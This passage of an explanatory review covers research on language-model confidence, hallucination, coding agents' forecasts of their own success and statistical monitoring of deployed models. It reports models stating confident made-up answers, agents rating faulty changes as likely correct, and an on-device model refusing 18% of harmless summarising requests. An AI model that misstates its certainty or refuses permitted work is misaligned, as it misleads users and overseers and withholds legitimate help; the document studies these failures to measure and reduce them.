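An image classifier computes a probability for each class in a fixed list, so its confidence is easy to find. A language model writes free text, and the probabilities it computes as it writes do not directly give the chance that its answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. Its replies gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked certain, and only the disagreement between them revealed that the model was guessing.

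### Four measures of confidence

Token probability is the probability that the model writes a particular token next, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. If the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test, that probability can serve as the model's confidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that it is less useful for free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and its probability is split among them.

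Agreement is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning. It estimates how likely the model is to give that answer again, so a model that repeats a misconception every time has 100% agreement even though the answer is wrong.

Stated confidence is a figure the model writes, such as "90% sure". The model generates it like any other text, so it reflects the chance of being right only if training has tied it to results. The correct figure also depends on when the model states it, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) explain in *CALIBER*. Before reasoning, the model should state the share of its attempts at the question that would succeed. After answering, it should state the chance that this particular answer is right. A model that solves a problem in six of ten attempts should state 60% beforehand, and ideally close to 100% after a successful attempt and close to 0% after a failed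 one.

A probe is a small formula that predicts from a model's activations whether the model will answer a question correctly. Researchers fit it using questions with known answers, and its output estimates how often the model was right on questions that produced similar activations.

Suppose we ask a model when a little-known bridge opened. It writes "1931" 40% of the time, "It opened in 1931" 20% of the time, and other years the rest of the time. The reply "1931" then has a probability of 40%, but 60% of the replies agree on that year. The model may also write that it is 95% sure, while a probe gives 30%. The 40% and the 60% can both accurately describe what the model writes, even if the bridge opened in 1934.

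In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues prompted models to output "true" or "false" and used the token probability of "true" as a measure of confidence, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Confidence Before Answering*.

Users often have to rely on a model's stated confidence because the other three measures are unavailable or impractical. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that most commercial APIs do not give access to token probabilities or internal activations, and that sampling several answers at every step multiplies an agent's cost and delay.

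### An on-device model that is almost always certain

A language model's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether its answers are right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 70 percentage points, which implies that only about 29% of its answers were right. The audit may have counted some correct answers as wrong, because it required answers to match a reference text after minor clean-up. But stated confidence was also useless for ranking answers, with a failure-detection AUROC of 0.47, and three other small models did little better (0.47 to 0.52).

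When asked a question with a false premise, such as one about something that does not exist, Apple's model gave a confident made-up answer 69% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for the other three models. It also refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, so the made-up answers were not simply due to a reluctance to refuse.

Users could not have spotted the errors from the wording. A classifier that used 15 visible features, such as length and hedging words, separated right from wrong confident answers with an AUROC of only 0.55. Agreement among five answers separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school maths. App developers can therefore make an app abstain when repeated answers disagree. In the researchers' tests, this cut confident made-up answers from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the questions still answered from 43% to 83%, but it required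 more computation and led to more abstentions.

### Internal signals that track accuracy better

A model's activations can be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They measured how often each model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, then fitted a linear probe to predict this from the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

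Miao and Ungar then fitted another probe to predict the model's stated confidence. The two probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The researchers conclude that the model has the information but does not use it when it states a figure. The low similarity is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because probes with very different weights can still make similar predictions if the activations they use vary together. The researchers also fitted the two probes on different prompts.

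The directions for high confidence and high accuracy in the model's activations were less aligned when the model gave an answer and a confidence rating in the same reply. Their cosine similarity was then as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. Miao and Ungar therefore ask for the rating separately and adjust the activations until the stated confidence matches the probe's estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

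It is less clear that probes help on unfamiliar tasks. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li and colleagues trained probes and separate assessor models on maths problems, and the gains in calibration did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions. They also tested the average probability of the question's tokens as a measure of confidence. It was a poor measure because it mostly reflects how familiar the wording is, and a hard problem can have ordinary wording.

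### Tests that reward guessing

Part of the explanation for confident errors goes back to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to false statements even if the text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, then consider how this classifier would do on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. If it misclassifies a share *m* of them, the share of false statements that the model generates is at least

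$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no classifier can beat chance on it, so *m* is close to 1/2. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, so a calibrated model that always names a date will be wrong almost every time. More generally, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, which has had only pretraining, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

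A model can escape this bound by giving up calibration, for example by always answering "I don't know". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the same idea, describes later stages of training as reducing false statements but worsening calibration.

A language model can state a falsehood flatly even when its token probabilities are not overconfident. If it is asked for a date it does not know and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it may be perfectly calibrated, but when it has to write something, it picks one date and states it as flatly as any other fact. Later training could teach it to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't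 know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer and stating the threshold *t* in the instructions. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

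OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it was wrong almost three times as often. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. A model that always answered "I don't know" would score 0, higher than both, so even a score that penalises wrong answers is a poor summary by itself.

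This comparison does not show that scoring caused the difference, since the two models differ in many other ways. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described his work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". Experiments that change only the reward or the training examples give better evidence of the cause.

### What models learn to do with unfamiliar questions

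Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, giving it 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. One version also got −3 for abstaining, and another got 0. On a question with four options, a random guess scores −1.75 on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3), which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the test questions became less familiar, the version that lost points for abstaining guessed more often, and the other version abstained more often.

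CALIBER reports results for a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems but not calibration. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 54% to 60%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 25 to 40 points.

Fine-tuning on example answers can have a similar effect. If a model lacks the knowledge to answer some of its fine-tuning questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions look like overall. Kang and colleagues write the best single guess for all of them as

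$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

where *U* is the set of unfamiliar examples, *s*ᵢ is the training answer to example *i*, and *L* is the loss. They predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever it later met an unfamiliar question.

In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples had answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but always B or C for unfamiliar ones. The model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but its answers approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

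Developers can use the same mechanism to train a model to abstain. When Kang and colleagues labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they applied the label to the same share of questions regardless of familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Developers therefore need to find out which examples are unfamiliar to their base model. Kang and colleagues did this by sampling 12 answers to each trivia question and counting the wrong ones.

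Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, have the same weakness. When all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were correct answers, it later rated unfamiliar answers as correct. Such a reward model could teach a language model to make things up. All these experiments used a small, old model, but they changed only the training data or the reward, so they are good evidence that either can cause confident guessing.

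### Preference training and familiar names

Many developers also train models on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer an assured tone whether or not it is justified, this training will reinforce that tone. The evidence comes mostly from comparing models before and after several kinds of training, which doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. According to OpenAI plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the base versions of Qwen and Llama stated an average confidence of 19% to 67%, depending on the test, while the versions trained to follow instructions stated about 88%.

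Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more specific cause of made-up answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it has too little information to answer. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. When asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model declined to answer. When researchers activated the features for a known answer, it quite consistently replied that Batkin played chess.

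This also happens without intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. Half-familiar names may be riskier than completely unfamiliar ones. The intervention is good evidence that these features can cause made-up answers, but it doesn't show how many they cause in ordinary use. The method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

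### Coding agents' forecasts of their own success

A coding agent's confidence has to cover a whole task, which may include dozens of decisions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) adapts this to the probability that an agent will complete a task.

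The experiment used 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. After the attempt, the second copy judged the finished change, either in an ordinary review or with instructions to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimates.

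| Model | Actual success | Before the task | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | Ordinary review | Bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was too high except Claude's at 75% of the steps, which was 10 points too low. Estimates fell during the task by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so an operator who stopped every run whose estimate dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

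The estimates also separated good changes from bad ones poorly. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the task and 0.51 to 0.58 in the ordinary review. All three models did slightly better before the task, when they had less information, but 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After reviewing a tidy but faulty change, it estimated 82%.

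Telling the model to look for bugs sometimes led it to an error that it had missed. In an ordinary review, the model gave an incorrect change to a library catalogue an 85% chance of being right. When told to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and lowered its estimate to 25%.

The benefit differed between models, though. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by an average of 11 points for good changes and 12 for bad ones, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked about as well. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points for good changes and 18 for bad ones, and Claude by 8 and 16. This suggests that both models detected some errors, although neither difference was statistically significant. The bug search also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

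All three models now have successors, whose forecasts may be better or worse. Later work on agents found a similar problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (August 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

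An agent's calibration on each step does not determine its chance of completing a task. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on every step, is right on 90% of them, and has to get ten steps in a row right. It is equally well calibrated on individual steps however its errors are spread across runs. If the errors are independent, it succeeds about 35% of the time. If they all fall in the same tenth of its runs, it succeeds 90% of the time. If every run contains exactly one error, it never succeeds.

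An agent may also have low confidence because the request is unclear. If someone asks a shopping agent for a shirt without giving a size or colour, the agent should ask for the missing details. Matsnev had agents give one figure for confidence in their next action and another for how much of the request was missing. In simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately vague, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by an average of 73% across five models, compared with agents that gave a single figure.

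### Why stated confidence stays high after training

Developers can train a model to be calibrated by rewarding it for stating confidence levels that match its results. A common reward is *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) used this reward to train Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The trained model's pass rate was 39.1% lower on the maths benchmark MinervaMath than on Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model can therefore remain overconfident on harder problems even after training that penalises overconfidence.

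Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the figures that models state before this training. Three open models they tested nearly always chose from a few high values, and fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. If a model states value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, the training signal for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

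where *u*ᵢ is the average calibration reward for stating it, and *J* is the average over all the values that the model states.

Suppose a model gets 30% of a certain kind of question right and always states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. The average reward is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%, so it should learn to state 30%. If it states 30% only 1% of the time, the training signal for stating 30% is 0.01 × (−0.21 + 0.63), or about 0.004. If it states both figures equally often, the signal is about 0.106, roughly 25 times as strong.

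One remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The target for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. Across 16 benchmarks, this step improved both calibration and how well confidence distinguished right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested.

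### How far calibration training carries over

Calibration training would be of limited use if it worked only on the kind of task used in training. Finlay and colleagues trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training compares the first figure with the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that particular answer was right.

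They then tested the models on other maths problems, GPQA, general trivia (TriviaQA) and SimpleQA. The table gives results for the later figure before and after calibration training, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Test | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 20.8 → 2.8 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 13.7 → 2.2 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 41.9 → 9.3 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 24.8 → 2.5 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
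| TriviaQA | 27.6 → 8.2 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 29.8 → 11.1 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 72.0 → 29.6 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 88.7 → 39.9 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Much of the improvement carried over to subjects that were not in the calibration training. The maths results are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same test to choose which stage of training to report. They did not use the other three tests to make this choice.

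The gains were weakest where the models had the least knowledge. Both answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so the remaining ECE implies that their average stated confidence was still roughly 35% (7B) and 45% (30B). On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC did not change. It had learned to state lower confidence on these questions, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

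Li and colleagues also found that calibration training can carry over to other kinds of question. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths to state its confidence before answering, its ECE fell from 54 to 9 points on maths and from 66 to 14 on factual questions. Finlay and colleagues used a simplified version of this method on their 30-billion-parameter model. Its ECE on maths was 2.3 points, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, which suggests that it stated nearly the same confidence every time. It did much worse on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 75.6 points.

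Good calibration on familiar problems can be a poor guide to which training method will stay well calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version of CALIBER with the targets swapped, so that the early confidence estimate had to match the single result and the later one had to match the overall success rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than the original on maths (2.4 points compared with 2.8) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (52.9 points compared with 29.6).

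## Detecting rising error when correct answers arrive

A system's confidence can stay high while its reliability falls, so the most direct check is to score its decisions against the correct answers as they arrive. The aim is to detect harmful shifts, which raise the error rate above a tolerated level, and to ignore harmless ones. That level should depend on how much harm the errors cause.

A general test for change cannot tell whether a change has raised the error rate. In the earlier example of outpatients, ward patients and intensive-care patients, different changes in the mix raised the error rate, lowered it or left it the same, and with a large enough sample the test would have detected all of them. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore argues that a monitor should separate harmful shifts from benign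 ones, rather than covariate shifts from label shifts.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose a hospital tolerates a 10% error rate from its classifier. Each week it tests on new patients whether the classifier exceeds that rate, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. Over 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if the error rate never rises. Pooling all the data so far does not solve the problem. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an analyst who recomputed an ordinary confidence bound as data accumulated, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded the intended limit of 10%.

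The hospital could use a stricter threshold. If it labels 100 decisions a week and raises an alarm at 21 or more errors, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 4%. But if the error rate rises to 15%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only 7%, so the average wait is about 15 weeks. The rule also ignores earlier weeks, so fifteen errors a week for ten weeks would never trigger it, although 150 errors in 1,000 decisions is more than five standard errors above 10%.

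### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets an analyst check the accumulated evidence after every label. One such test measures evidence as winnings from betting. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system is wrong more than 10% of the time. Each wrong decision multiplies the stake by 2.8, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.8. If the stake reaches 20, the analyst raises an alarm.

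Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the stake after *t* decisions as

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i\,(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

where *z*ᵢ is the loss on decision *i* (1 if wrong and 0 if right, or anything in between), ε is the tolerated level and λᵢ is the size of the bet. The analyst must choose λᵢ before seeing the label, and it must be less than 1/ε so that the stake cannot become negative. With ε at 0.1 and λ at 2, the factors are 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 and 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

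If the error rate is exactly 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is 5%, the expected factor is 0.9, so the analyst loses on average. In a fair or losing game, no choice of when to stop can raise the expected stake above its starting value of 1. But if the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than 5%, stopping there would give an expected stake of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This is Ville's inequality, named after Jean Ville for a 1939 work.

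If the error rate rises to 30%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.3 ln 2.8 + 0.7 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153 per decision. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to raise an alarm, which takes about 20 labelled decisions. The true average number of decisions is slightly higher because the stake usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. The number also varies by chance, and three errors at the start are enough for an alarm, since 2.8³ is about 22.

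The best bet size depends on how high the system's error rate has become. The table gives the approximate number of labelled decisions before an alarm, for the bet above and for the best fixed bet at each error rate.

| True error rate | Factors 2.8 and 0.8 | Best factors | Decisions with best factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Usually no alarm | 1.5 and 0.94 | 245 |
| 20% | 109 | 2 and 0.89 | 67 |
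| 30% | 20 | 3 and 0.78 | 20 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 and 0.56 | 6 |

At a 15% error rate, the bet of 2.8 and 0.8 is too large, because its frequent small losses outweigh its occasional large gains. The analyst does not know the new error rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues adjust λ after each label, using the average and variance of the model's losses so far.

The guarantee against false alarms holds even when decisions depend on earlier ones. Timans and colleagues assume only that, given everything observed so far, the expected loss on the next decision never exceeds the tolerated level. Allowing for this dependence suits language models because, as Xie points out, users adapt their prompts to earlier replies. But the assumption is stricter than an average error rate of 10%. Suppose a coding agent is wrong 10% of the time overall but 50% of the time immediately after a mistake. Three errors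 in a row then have a probability of 2.5%, compared with 0.1% if errors were independent, so false alarms could be more common than the guarantee allows.

With a fixed bet, a long run of low error delays the alarm. After 1,000 decisions at an error rate of 5%, the stake has typically shrunk to about 10⁻⁷⁰ of its starting value. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 1,070 decisions, instead of the 20 it would take from the starting stake. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by betting nothing while the average loss over recent decisions is within the tolerated level. Averaging over fewer decisions detects a rise sooner, but makes the average more sensitive to chance.

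Another remedy is to start a new bet at every decision and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. With so many bets, a false alarm will happen eventually, so the analyst instead controls the average run length, which is the average number of decisions before a false alarm. G. Lorden showed in 1971 that this number is at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 20 is too low to be useful, since it might allow a false alarm every 20 decisions. With a threshold of 20,000, a bet that starts when the error rate jumps to 30% takes about 65 decisions to reach it, however long the good record was before the jump. *E-detectors* (2022) develops a general theory of such methods. Controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm often makes detection slower, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

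### Comparing current error with an uncertain baseline

The bet treats the tolerated level as a known number. A team may instead want an alarm when error has risen by a certain amount above the validated baseline, which is itself an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper bound *U* on the baseline error and, after each new label, a lower bound *L*ₜ on the current error. They raise an alarm when

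$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where ε_tol is the tolerated rise. The bounds on current error hold for all times at once, so the team can check as often as it likes. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled validation cases put *U* about 2.5 percentage points above the measured baseline. With a tolerated rise of 5 points, the lower bound on current error had to exceed the measured baseline by 7.5 points before an alarm.

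They tested the method on a small network trained on clean handwritten digits. They gave it altered digits in batches of 50 and tolerated a rise of 10 points in its error rate. Only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although to a person this is probably the least harmful of the alterations. In another test, a classifier returned a set of possible labels for each photograph. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often.

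The method assumes bounded losses and independent cases, but it allows the distribution of cases to keep changing. When the distribution does change, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which is slow to reflect recent changes. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time for 10,000 decisions and 30% of the time afterwards. The average takes about 3,333 more decisions to reach 15%. Timans and colleagues monitor the present error rate instead. They tested this on satellite images, using a classifier trained on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection and tested on the last five. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, betting had the shortest detection delays. MAPIE, an open-source software library, includes a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor.

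### Adapting to mild changes in the inputs

An alarm about the error rate does not show why the rate rose. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to identify the cause and react faster. The method scores each new case by the size of its prediction error, such as the difference between the predicted and actual values. It converts this score to a conformal *p*-value, which is the share of scores in a labelled calibration set that are larger than the new one. If the new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the *p*-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Many small *p*-values in a row mean that the errors are unusually large.

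An analyst can also bet on small values of *p* by multiplying the stake by 1.5 − *p*, which is 1.4 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.6 when *p* is 0.9. The average factor is 1 if nothing has changed, so the same limit on false alarms applies. The stake over time is a conformal martingale. The researchers split the stake between betting on small values, betting on large values and not betting.

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change in the scores. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, it behaved similarly under a slow harmless change and a slow harmful one. WATCH therefore weights each calibration case by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which is how common its input is now relative to before. If patients over 70 have become twice as common, each calibration patient over 70 counts twice. If the weights are right and the correct answers for each input have not changed, the *p*-values are again spread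 evenly and the martingale is not expected to grow.

A second martingale uses only the inputs. When it rises, the system begins to estimate weights. Comparing it with the main martingale also helps diagnose the kind of shift. For example, suppose a sepsis classifier uses only age. If more young adults arrive, and the calibration set includes many of them, weighting can correct for the change and the main martingale stays low. If the new patients are much older than almost anyone in the calibration set, there are too few similar cases to weight, and both martingales rise. If a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, the age distribution stays the same, so only the main martingale rises, which points to concept shift.

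In a test on data from a US survey of medical spending, the mix of inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the true values, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for a mild change that set off the ordinary martingale, but it did raise one when the change was severe.

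The researchers also simulated concept shifts and compared their own detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, with the tolerated rise set to zero. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm over 200 runs. The first two delay columns are for tests with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for restarted tests with an average run length of 20,000.

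| Data | WATCH, 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% | WATCH, restarted | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast as its rival when the rival ran without restarts, but restarting the rival removed most of that advantage. The restarted rival needs much more computation than WATCH because its computation grows with the square of the number of cases. The two methods also test different things. WATCH tests for any change in the distribution of errors that its weights cannot explain, so it should also raise an alarm if a concept shift makes the predictions better. A hospital that cares only about harm would still have to check whether the error rate had risen.

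WATCH can also misdiagnose the cause of an alarm. If the inputs and the correct answers change together, as they probably did for sepsis in April 2020, both martingales can rise, and WATCH would attribute the alarm to the inputs. The team has corrected its main theorem, which had omitted the assumption that new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones. The correction does not affect the experiments, because the assumption holds automatically in the setting tested.

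### Many model-made labels and a few true ones

True labels are often the scarcest part of monitoring. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with labels from another model. Suppose a helper model checks 1,500 of a system's decisions and marks 12% as wrong. People check another 100 and find 15 errors, of which the helper misses 5, and it also marks one correct decision as wrong. It therefore reports 11% errors where the truth is 15%. Adding the 4 missing points to the helper's 12% gives an estimate of 16%. In general, the estimate is

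$$\hat R = \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(R_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

where *R* is the average loss according to true labels, *R̃* is the average loss according to the helper, and η sets how much to rely on the helper. The example uses an η of 1.

Even a poor helper's mistakes cancel out on average, so its quality affects only the estimate's precision. In the example, the standard error is about 2.6 points, versus 3.6 with the 100 true labels alone, so the helper improves precision about as much as another 95 true labels would. Zhang and colleagues set η from earlier data and rely less on a helper that has tracked the true losses badly. They feed the estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which keeps its false-alarm guarantee.

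The guarantee holds without any assumption about the helper, but the cases with true labels must be a random sample of the current cases, with at least one labelled case at every step. If staff label only the decisions that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

In the experiments, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for most uses. On photographs with increasing noise, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same test using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm.

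They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the helper and step 530 without it. With a better helper, GPT-4.1, and an adjustable η, the average alarm came at step 450, a delay of 170 steps instead of about 250.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose a classifier predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and the hospital discharges 20 patients a day. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the labels from one day's 20 patients may be enough to trigger an alarm. But the last of those labels takes 30 days to arrive, and by then the hospital will have discharged another 600 patients.

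Late labels can also arrive in a misleading order. If the classifier predicts that 100 patients will not return and 8 of them do, the hospital learns of each return on the day it happens but can confirm the other 92 only after 30 days. Every label that arrives before then therefore reveals an error, and the first three would set off the betting alarm. The hospital can avoid this by waiting the full 30 days before using any label from a given day's patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works with batches of delayed labels like these.

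### Labels for only some decisions

Often the decision determines whether anyone looks for the right answer. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Suppose a classifier clears 900 patients, of whom 20 have cancer, an error rate of 2.2%. Of those 900, doctors biopsy the 50 who look most worrying and find 10 cancers. Among these labelled patients, the classifier was wrong 20% of the time, nine times the true rate. If the doctors trusted the classifier and stopped ordering these biopsies, the number of recorded errors would fall to zero, but the classifier would still have missed 20 cancers.

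If the analyst knows each case's chance of getting a label, they can correct for this by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to get one. A patient with a one-in-ten chance of a biopsy would count as ten patients. But Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that these chances are hard to estimate because doctors' trust in a system changes over time. Very small chances also produce huge weights, which can increase false alarms. A random audit avoids both problems where it is feasible. A software company can have engineers review a random 5% of a coding agent's edits, but a hospital cannot order biopsies at random.

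### Labels that the decision has altered

A decision can also change the outcome that would have served as its label. TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital. But if a patient receives antibiotics and recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm. Suppose the system flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate under standard care, and treatment prevents this in half of the 60. Only 30 then deteriorate, so the share of alerts that appear correct falls from 60% to 30%, although the system has not changed.

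*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) shows that if doctors mostly treat patients whom the system considers high-risk, the bias makes its high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are and its low-risk predictions look more accurate. Some predictions may also be self-fulfilling. For example, doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient from the emergency department if the system predicted readmission.

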